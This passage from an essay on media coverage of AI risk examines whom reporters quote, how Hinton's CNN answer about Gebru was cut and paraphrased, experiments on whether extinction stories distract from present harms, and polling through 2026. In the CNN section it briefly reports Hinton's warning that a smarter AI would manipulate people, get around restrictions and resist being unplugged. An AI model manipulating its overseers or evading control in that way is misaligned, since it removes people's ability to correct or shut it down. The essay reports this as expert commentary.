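| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets reported more discrimination than left-leaning outlets did, but often of a different kind, such as chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini portraying America's founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage programs that discriminate against applicants of color and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Only the left-leaning examples resemble the work of Joy Buolamwini or Timnit Gebru. In coverage of AI safety and system failures, left-leaning outlets focused on flimsy safeguards in chatbots, while right-leaning ones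 focused on mass harm and extinction.

### Few articles, many readers

Extinction did not dominate AI news by number of articles. But the studies count an obscure article and a magazine cover equally, and Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is about readership. Steve Rose of The Guardian tweeted that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

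These are anecdotes, but readership on that scale could give extinction a larger share of what people read than of what was published. Suppose 7% of the articles about AI's harms concern extinction, and each draws five times as many readers as each of the others. In every 100 articles, the 7 on extinction would then draw as many readers as 35 of the others. Extinction would account for 35/(35 + 93), or about 27%, of the reading, which is still a minority but almost four times its share of the articles.

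Wire stories can widen the gap further. The Associated Press report on the extinction statement appeared on many sites at once, but Ryazanov and colleagues removed duplicate and nearly duplicate articles before they counted. Removing them is sensible for a study of language, but it hides how many places carried the same warning. A few reporters also have unusual reach. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets. Cade Metz, who broke the story of Hinton's departure, wrote more than 200 of them.

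The 7.2% figure for existential risk is also an average over 34 months, and the share was probably much higher in the days around 30 May 2023, when the BBC wrote that coverage of the threat had "snowballed" since the pause letter. Weiss-Blatt's charge is therefore truer of the covers and most-read lists of that spring than of the press as a whole.

Journalists write negative stories to hold companies accountable as well as to attract readers. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that journalists hold nobody accountable by congratulating a company on great AI. That is a good defense of reporting on an actual failure, such as a wrongful arrest, but a weaker one when journalists repeat an executive's warning in a headline without asking what the executive's company will do about it.

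## Whose words were quoted, and which words

A reporter chooses whom to call and which of their sentences to quote. After the hearing in Harwick, a reporter who phones only Paul Lind will write about AI systems that escape control. One who phones both researchers but quotes only Ana Reyes's remark about distraction will leave out what she said about housing aid. Researchers have counted whom reporters call. Cuts are harder to study because readers can judge them only by comparing the quotation with the original.

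### Whom reporters call

The best-known count is in the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 factsheet by J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues. They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then searched for their names in 114 major news outlets from 1980 to September 2019. They counted mentions, so the totals include scholars who were named but not quoted.

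The ten scholars mentioned most in the news received 77% of the British mentions and 70% of the American ones, while more than half of the scholars in each country received none. Ryazanov and colleagues later mistakenly summarized this as the ten most cited scholars taking 70% of the media space. The ten scholars whom other researchers cited most received only 7.5% of British mentions and 3.6% of American ones. Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between how often scholars were cited and how often they were mentioned in the news.

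A tie to a company mattered much more. The 49 scholars who had one made up 16% of the sample and received 65% of the mentions, but only 18% of the academic citations. Brennen and colleagues offered two explanations. Big technology companies have press offices that send journalists a steady supply of stories, and they also hire prominent academics. One British journalist told them that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". If the second explanation is right, some of the scholars were hired because they were already famous.

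The study drew its sample from citation rankings, so the share of women in it, 6%, doesn't reflect journalists' choices, though Ryazanov and colleagues described it as a bias against female experts. Women's share of mentions does reflect those choices, and it differed by country. Eight American women received 11.4% of American mentions, about twice their share of the sample, while ten British women received 1.4% of British mentions, about a fifth of their share. With so few women, one or two well-known scholars could account for much of the American result.

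Journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they return to the same people because a new source takes time to find and may not say anything usable. One said that reporters who find someone with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with them for too long. A tabloid reporter admitted to reworking quotes from other outlets' articles and called it "basically bridging the line with stealing". AI ethicists could also benefit from reused quotes, as Margaret Mitchell did when Fox Business and PC Gamer repeated what she had told Reuters about the pause letter.

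The study ended three years before ChatGPT's release, and it included only scholars who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a specialty. A linguist such as Emily Bender would have been included only if she had listed one of these. The figures therefore show that reporters relied on a few people with company ties, but not how often reporters consulted AI ethicists.

### Later counts

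More recent studies cover more kinds of sources:

| Study | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* (2026) | 2,548 news items in Spanish digital newspapers | Women were 23.6% of 4,132 sources |
| AKAS, a consultancy, in The Guardian | Online news about AI in English-speaking countries, 2023 | Outlets quoted men 3.7 times as often as women |
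| Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* | A sample of New York Times articles, January to March 2024 | 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry |
| Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026), in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* ("Who can speak about artificial intelligence?") | 311 articles in El País and El Mundo, January to June 2025 | Women were 26.8% of 529 sources |

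A ratio of 3.7 to 1 means that women supplied about 21% of the quotations, so their share in all three results is between a fifth and just over a quarter. Such low shares aren't unique to AI coverage. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández cite the Global Media Monitoring Project, a long-running survey of the news, which found that women are about a quarter of the people in news stories of all kinds.

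The topics on which reporters quoted women matter more to the debate about AI risk. In the Spanish articles from 2017 to 2021, women appeared more often in stories about equality, education and culture, and men in stories about robotics, economics, politics and software. If English-language reporters did the same, readers would have met women mostly as critics of AI's social effects and men as experts on the technology. A dispute between AI ethicists and AI safety researchers would then look like one between women and men, regardless of how many of each worked in the two fields.

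Sam Altman received a large share of the attention in 2023. According to the analysis in The Guardian, articles that referred to AI mentioned him twice as often as all the women on Time's list of the 100 most influential people in AI combined. Maite Taboada, a professor at Simon Fraser University who leads a project that tracks the gender of people quoted in the news, said that Altman "takes up a lot of oxygen", particularly in discussions of regulation. Some of this imbalance is understandable because Altman ran the company behind the year's biggest technology story, and lost and regained the job within days.

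The same problem affects Barakat's 67%. A story about OpenAI will quote people from OpenAI, and a count of everyone quoted doesn't separate the subjects of a story from the experts who assess it. Barakat also doesn't give the number of articles in the sample. Still, only 3.5% of the people mentioned in the articles came from civil society organizations, and an imbalance that large is hard to explain by the choice of stories.

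Barakat also examined the labels that Times reporters gave their sources. They called people in the industry "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article reported that "civil society groups and academics" were worried about lost jobs, disinformation and disrupted elections, but it didn't name any of the groups or academics. Readers didn't learn what evidence these critics had or what laws they might propose.

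None of these counts shows whether reporters favored AI ethicists or people who gave extinction warnings. Sorting people by employer puts Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face in the same category as Altman, and it moves Geoffrey Hinton from industry to academia on the day he leaves Google, though his opinions stay the same. To compare the two groups, a researcher would have to record what each person said about AI's dangers.

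Relying heavily on industry sources could hurt both groups. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study of three newspapers announced by the University of Manchester, thought journalists had served big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance" to the way companies develop and release it. That description fits both Timnit Gebru and people who want to stop the development of superintelligence.

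### One answer in several versions

On 2 May 2023, the day after The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, Jake Tapper interviewed him on CNN (2023). Hinton said that a system much smarter than people would be good at manipulating them and, because it could program, would find ways around restrictions. Tapper then brought up whistleblowers who had warned about AI in earlier years. He named one, Gebru, and said Google had forced her out "for voicing his concerns". He asked Hinton, "do you wish that you had stood behind the whistleblower's more?"

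Hinton first pointed out that Gebru is a woman, and Tapper apologized. The rest of the answer had three parts:

1. The whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine".
2. "I think it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first."
3. Their concerns "aren't as existentially serious as the idea of these things" becoming more intelligent than people "and taking over".

(CNN's transcript is a rush job that turns "Timnit" into "Tim". A forum post, *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, has a cleaner version with the same substance.)

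Hinton's answer is open to criticism even when quoted in full. Tapper had asked about support for colleagues, and Hinton never said whether he wished he had given it. Someone can defend a colleague's right to publish without thinking her subject is the most important one. Hinton's second point explains why he waited to speak about his own worries, but not why he was silent about Gebru's treatment. Tapper didn't press him and moved on to a clip of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

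CNN's written story framed Hinton differently from the interview. Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* presented him as a whistleblower, opening with his remark that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Hinton had made the remark on the program a few minutes after failing to say whether he should have supported earlier whistleblowers.

Margaret Mitchell made the criticism without relying on the clip. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) published on 3 May, she said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. Her complaint is about his conduct at the company, so a reporter can check the facts it depends on.

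That same week Fast Company interviewed Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She had organized Google employees against a military contract and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. In the interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, the interviewer told her that Hinton had said Gebru's ideas were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

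Fast Company's version kept two of Hinton's words but left out the AI takeover, the danger he had been comparing with "their concerns." It also replaced "their concerns" with Gebru's ideas and compared them with his. These changes made Hinton seem to be ranking himself above a colleague, when on CNN he had ranked one danger above another.

Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would say that the harms happening now, which fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, "aren't existential". Hinton had said that they weren't *as* existentially serious. She imagined him reasoning that the harms are not existential "to me" because he is rich, whereas a superintelligent machine would threaten the power of men like him. The interviewer was partly responsible for her misreading, because she was responding to a two-word quotation.

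The interviewer also asked whether people should worry that AI "will come to life and wipe out humanity". Whittaker replied that there was no evidence that today's models have "the spark of consciousness", and that people can still unplug the servers. On CNN, Hinton had talked about a machine that manipulates people, and had not mentioned consciousness. His argument could also answer her point about unplugging, because the machine could manipulate whoever would have to unplug it. Fast Company's readers didn't see that argument, and instead saw Whittaker reject one he hadn't made on CNN.

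Her best argument was that warnings work only if the people who give them are safe, so senior colleagues who stay silent while a company punishes critics are "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. This argument didn't depend on Hinton's exact words. When the interviewer quoted his remark that it is easier to speak after leaving, she agreed that it was easier but doubted that it was more effective. She preferred collective action by workers, who can refuse to build something.

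In her August article for Rolling Stone India, Lorena O'Neil quoted more of the answer, including the whole comparison with AI "taking over" but not the other two points. She also asked Hinton whether he stood by the comparison. He replied that smarter-than-human AI was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", even though these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". O'Neil printed his reply in full, then wrote that, "in other words", Hinton was "more concerned about his hypothetical than the present reality".

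O'Neil's paraphrase changed Hinton's meaning by dropping the urgency. Hinton had compared how bad two dangers were and added that people must deal with one of them now. Similarly, a city engineer may think a dam failure would be far worse than a burst water main and still send the repair crew to the water main first. O'Neil turned Hinton's comparison into a choice between a fantasy and real people.

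| Version | What it kept of Hinton's words | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| CNN's interview | The question and the full answer | He thinks an AI takeover is the graver danger, and he avoided the question about supporting colleagues |
| Fast Company's question | "Existentially serious" | He thinks his ideas matter more than Gebru's |
| Whittaker's reply | The word "existential" | He denies that present harms threaten anyone's existence |
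| O'Neil's first quotation | The comparison with a takeover | He used the ranking of dangers to excuse his silence |
| Hinton's second answer | A complete sentence | He thinks a takeover is the graver danger and bias is urgent |
| O'Neil's paraphrase | None | He cares more about speculation than about people whom AI is harming |

### What happened to the ethicists' words

The CNN interview also put Gebru at a disadvantage, because Tapper told viewers that she had voiced concerns but not what they were. They heard a famous scientist rank those concerns below the end of humanity without hearing about prejudice in training data or the other subjects of "Stochastic Parrots". A single clause about biased language models would have let viewers make the comparison themselves.

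*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives an earlier example. In April 2022 The New York Times Magazine ran a long article on language models with the line "Some skeptics argue that the software is capable only of blind mimicry". Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the magazine had treated Bender and other critics only as skeptics instead of engaging with their substantive points.

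The label is more damaging than it seems because it leaves out a criticism that could become more important as the technology improves. A more capable model can still repeat prejudices from its training text, and more people will use it. But if critics think only that the software is a mimic, every impressive new model counts against them. Readers who knew Bender only as someone unimpressed by chatbots might reasonably have stopped listening to her when ChatGPT came out.

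Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence is itself a clipped sentence ending in an ellipsis, so a reader would need the magazine's whole article to judge how fairly it treated Bender. Their complaint about the word "skeptics" is better supported than any claim about what the magazine left out. Barakat noticed the same habit in the Times two years later, when reporters typically presented experts from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they had said.

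### In defense of the reporters

Every quotation leaves something out. Tapper had one segment of a news program, and Fast Company said it had condensed and edited the interview. If reporters printed complete answers, they would have room for fewer people and would rely even more on a few famous sources.

Lack of space is a weaker excuse for some of these cuts than for others. A fair version of the CNN exchange takes fewer than 60 words:

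CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Hinton did not say, but replied that their concerns were different from his and less "existentially serious" than an AI takeover.

O'Neil had already printed the full answer, so deleting her paraphrase would have made the article shorter and more accurate.

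News value is a better defense of the choice of whom to quote. When a Turing Award winner leaves Google to warn about AI, that is news whether or not the warning is correct. Company employees also know things about unreleased products that outsiders can't. But being newsworthy doesn't qualify someone to judge every question. Hinton told Tapper that he was "not an expert on how to do regulation", and other interviewers could have asked someone else about it.

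A right of reply also helps. Fast Company asked Hinton for comment and noted that he didn't respond. O'Neil gave him another chance, and careful readers could see from his answer that her summary of it was wrong. She handled another reply in the same article much better, checking it against a document instead of replacing it with a paraphrase. Safiya Noble suspected that Google had scanned library books partly to collect material for training AI. A Google spokesperson answered that its generative models learn from data on the open web. O'Neil printed that and added that the company's own report on one of its models listed books among the training data, though this doesn't prove Noble's theory.

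### What critics want reporters to do

Kapoor and Narayanan drew up their checklist after they had analyzed more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Several of the 18 pitfalls concern sources:

- Treating company spokespeople, or researchers who built a tool, as neutral. A 2021 Financial Times article about software that monitors students during exams quoted almost nobody except its makers.
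- Repeating a company's publicity terms. A 2019 Times article on the grading program Bakpax reported that it could "read students' handwriting". The product shut down in 2022.
- Putting the limitations at the end. A 2019 CNN story suggested that AI might diagnose disease as well as doctors. Only near the end did it quote an expert who thought the real story was the "shoddy" way researchers test such systems.
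- Presenting people who explain the limitations as skeptics who can't see the technology's potential.

The list is useful because an editor can check a draft against it in a few minutes. But Kapoor and Narayanan didn't report how often each pitfall occurred. They also designed the list mainly to catch exaggerated claims about products, and none of its 18 items would have caught the paraphrase of Hinton, which made a warning sound less reasonable.

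They are also part of the wider dispute, and their introductory post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, ends with a version of the distraction claim. The advice is sound even for readers who disagree with that claim. For example, an editor could apply the item about skeptics to AI safety researchers, who are also treated unfairly when an article calls them doomers and omits their reasons.

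In July 2023 Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen wrote *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* for Columbia Journalism Review. According to Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, they advised reporters to resist hype, question the data and look into companies' labor practices. They also quoted the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who said that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's maker tells them and "end up becoming a PR machine themselves".

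Garance Burke, who worked on the Associated Press's guidelines for covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask the same questions about AI as about anything else, including how well a system performs, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. Reporters can likewise ask people who warn of extinction what evidence supports the warning and who would profit from the rules they propose. Reporters would learn more from Hinton or Gebru this way than by asking either one about the other.

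Some newsrooms have started to count the people they quote. A British technology journalist told Brennen and colleagues that their outlet tracked the gender of its sources because reporters "always end up going back to certain people". In The Guardian, Lars Damgaard Nielsen, who runs a company that uses AI to track gender and ethnic bias in the media, argued for automating such counts. Automated counts are easy to produce, and an editor could use them to find out, for example, that a month of AI stories had quoted four men for every woman. The editor would also need a record of each quotation's subject to find out whether the women had spoken only about bias and the men only about the technology.

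## What the coverage did to readers' views

In 2023, critics of extinction warnings mainly feared that people who worried about the end of humanity would stop caring about biased software and lost jobs. Researchers have since tested this on readers and mostly found evidence against it. They have done much less research on whether stories about a feud between doomers and ethicists, or profiles of people who warned early about AI, changed readers' trust in either group.

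### What the distraction claim says

The distraction claim is that present harms get less attention than they would without talk of extinction. This can be true even if attention to both rises, because attention to present harms might otherwise have risen faster.

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini objected to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She was concerned about how institutions award grants and write laws, so an experiment on newspaper readers can test only part of her complaint.

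In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the same claim as AI ethicists and the editors of Nature, warning against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". This fits poorly with the theory that technology companies benefit from talk of extinction, since one of the largest wanted less of it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents the claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and the second is that these effects distract from present harms. The argument holds for an effect only if it happened, talk of extinction caused it, and it took something away from work on present harms. Investment in AI did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made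 people more worried about extinction.

### The main experiment

The largest test on readers comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about extinction, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. The control group saw no headlines.

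Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Participants answered up to three kinds of questions about each danger. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. For "likelihood", they rated the chance of it happening within ten years. For "impact", they rated how significant it would be if it happened.

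The researchers registered 69 hypotheses before they collected the data, so they could not choose their predictions to fit the results. But with 69 tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect at all. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also reported adjusted p-values, which allow for the number of tests. The table shows how the group that read about extinction differed from the control group:

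| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing extinction-type risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (adjusted p below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

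The extinction headlines made readers think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point on the scale and the other 72 had stayed where they were. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

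If the distraction claim were true of readers, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Two of the three measures show no sign of a drop, and in Study 1 readers of the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing present harms. Reading one frightening story about AI may make others more believable.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that is no reason to ignore it, since 0.049 would hardly have been stronger evidence. The drop is also plausible, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate the impact of job losses a 7 instead of an 8.

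In Study 3, the rating rose by 0.11 instead of dropping. The p-value before adjustment implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so a true drop of 0.4 among these participants is unlikely, though a drop of 0.1 remains possible. Study 3 was a better test than Study 2 because it had more participants and each rated every statement about present harms, rather than one chosen at random. But it included no British participants, who made up half of the sample that had shown the drop.

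Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction and that present harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summarized this by saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. That is a reasonable inference, but none of the three questions measured worry directly. Someone may think job losses are far more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

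The researchers had no evident reason to want this result. They describe the extinction narrative as "largely speculative" and current harms as "real", so any sympathy they had was probably with the people who made the distraction claim.

### What five headlines can and can't show

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of The New York Times. This kept the tone similar across groups, so differences in the answers should come from the subject of the headlines, not their style. But it also means the experiment didn't test the most sensational coverage, such as a magazine cover with the words "The End of Humanity".

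Participants read the headlines once, whereas someone who followed the news in the spring of 2023 read about extinction for weeks. Repetition could strengthen the effect or make readers stop noticing the warnings. The control group had also lived through that coverage, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines in 2024 rather than the effect of the original coverage.

The choice of control group matters too. The people who saw no headlines are a good baseline for measuring the effect of adding extinction stories to someone's reading. But an editor with room for one AI story has to run the extinction story in place of another, and its readers then don't learn about the housing program that wrongly rejects applicants. A comparison with people who saw no headlines can't measure what readers miss when one story replaces another.

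Hoes and Gilardi recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but people who answer online surveys for money may know more about technology than the average newspaper reader.

The experiment also measured only private opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as if they were human, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals. The result doesn't settle what gets onto the political agenda, who receives funding, whose expertise counts or what regulators look at. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

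Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, had made a version of the distraction claim with Sayash Kapoor. He responded to the paper by writing that he had been wrong about the claim, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, but thought events had not borne out concern about the latter either. In his view, AI ethicists and AI safety advocates had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

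### Smaller experiments

Before Hoes and Gilardi, Daniel Friedrich had tested the distraction claim in a survey of 82 students. Some answered questions about AI safety first, and others started with questions about bias. Thinking about one subject first did not lower concern about the other. Students who started with AI safety were more supportive of policies against AI bias.

Friedrich's result agrees with the larger study but adds little to it. He compared the two question orders on three measures in each direction, and only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. If order had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the six would still pass the 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. The students also read survey questions, not news. Friedrich did the work in four weeks for a course run by BlueDot, an organization that trains people for careers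 in AI safety, so he had some reason to hope that the two fields were allies.

Another experiment tested whole articles. A University of Oxford student, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, ran it for her master's dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. A control group read no article, and the other groups each read a different article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, one focused on promising ways to reduce them, and one described the dangers first and then the ways to reduce them.

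The frightening article raised the perceived risk of extinction the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", the top of a 7-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But readers found it less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance.

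These results suggest that the tone of a story about extinction affects what readers want done about the risk. A reporter who explains possible remedies may build as much support for regulation as one who writes only about doom. But Johanna used a single article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. She warned that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. She also received money from Lightspeed Grants, a program with ties to the AI safety community. The results she posted don't cover present harms, so they can't test the distraction claim.

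*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) aimed to find which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

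Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues offered several explanations, including that people avoid reminders of death and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that these explanations hold for AI.

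This method ranks messages against one another, so the message in last place could still persuade many people. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether any message made people more willing to act than they already were. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health.

Messages about inequality also did poorly, although that theme is the closest to AI ethicists' work on discrimination. Messages about jobs and children worked best, but these were not the main subject of either group in 2023. If the ranking holds for news stories, reporters who covered the quarrel between the two groups were writing about the concerns that moved the public least.

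Two members of the team worked for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI risk. The other two worked for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The team treats extinction as a real danger and hopes that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce that danger, so it had no reason to belittle extinction warnings. But the foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising campaign subjects, and the test confirmed its strategy.

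### Money and laws

Testing Buolamwini's version of the claim means looking at budgets and legislation. The Ford Foundation is a major funder of work on AI's present harms. It gave Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That is an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how soon they would spend it.

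Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August awards before the extinction statement. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with an immediate loss of money.

The record on policy is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the Bletchley Park summit two days later, three of the four discussions about risks were related to extinction, and only one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organizers had said beforehand that existing international and national processes were better suited to bias, misinformation and job losses. That may be a sensible division of labor, but someone who thinks those processes are too weak could see it as a distraction.

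Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the extinction coverage in the spring of 2023 than in the months before. But interest in AI of every kind was growing, so the increase can't show whether the warnings raised interest in these topics, had no effect or slowed its growth. The warnings' effect on the grants and the executive order can't be determined either, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Geoffrey Hinton had not spoken out.

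### Polls in 2023 and 2026

On 3 April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics complained that an earlier question had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then ran a second poll that dropped the warning and first asked whether AI could end humanity at all, and it again found that 46% were concerned.

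The second poll also covered eight other possible causes of extinction. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and not far above an act of God (42%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so people can evidently be "somewhat concerned" about a threat without believing in it much.

In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilization. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reported that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The poll itself became a news story about AI's danger. Daily Sabah's headline, *61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity's future* (2023), dropped the word "could", as some headlines about the extinction statement did two weeks later.

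Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization with ties to effective altruism, polled Americans on the extinction statement within days of its release and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that the most common objection was that other priorities mattered more, which 36% of those who disagreed mentioned. These people did think extinction warnings were competing with other problems for attention, but the problem they raised especially often was climate change rather than biased software.

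Polls from autumn 2026 show much more worry. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compared general attitudes to AI in five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, from Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021.

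| Date | Pollster | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| 2–3 June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | Same as April | 43% |
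| March 2025 | YouGov | Same as April 2023 | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Same as April 2023 | 43% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The difference between 46% in the first row and 73% in the last doesn't show that fear of extinction rose, because the polls differed in wording and sampling. Saying that AI could "potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than saying it could "cause the end of the human race", so more people can agree that it concerns them. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov weights answers from a panel that anyone can join. Roser left out all polls that use such panels because they can be badly biased.

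YouGov asked the same question in all four polls and found no rise in Americans' concern about extinction. Concern was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, although Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit had all made news in between. The first poll came after the pause letter, however, so these results can't show whether the earliest coverage had an effect.

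In Britain, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by about the time of the extinction statement. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported the rise and connected it to "sensational claims making newspaper headlines". That explanation is plausible, but the release of ChatGPT in the same 15 months may also have contributed. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime barely changed, at 9% to 11%. News about AI may have changed which disaster came to mind without making people expect one sooner.

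The American increase since 2023 also has several possible causes besides press coverage:

- Jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.
- New events. Quinnipiac's poll followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents.
- Use of AI. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. Many more people use these tools now. The difference may partly reflect age, since adults under 30 were twice as worried as those over 65.
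- Politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the current figures at 61% and 44%.

The political split is particularly hard to explain by the 2023 coverage, which reached both liberals and conservatives. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. Later events must explain much of the change among liberals.

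Attitudes to AI also improved in the years right after the warnings of 2023, which should not have happened if the warnings had left a lasting fear. Gallup (2026) found two years of improvement before Americans cooled toward AI in 2026. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults in the same survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.
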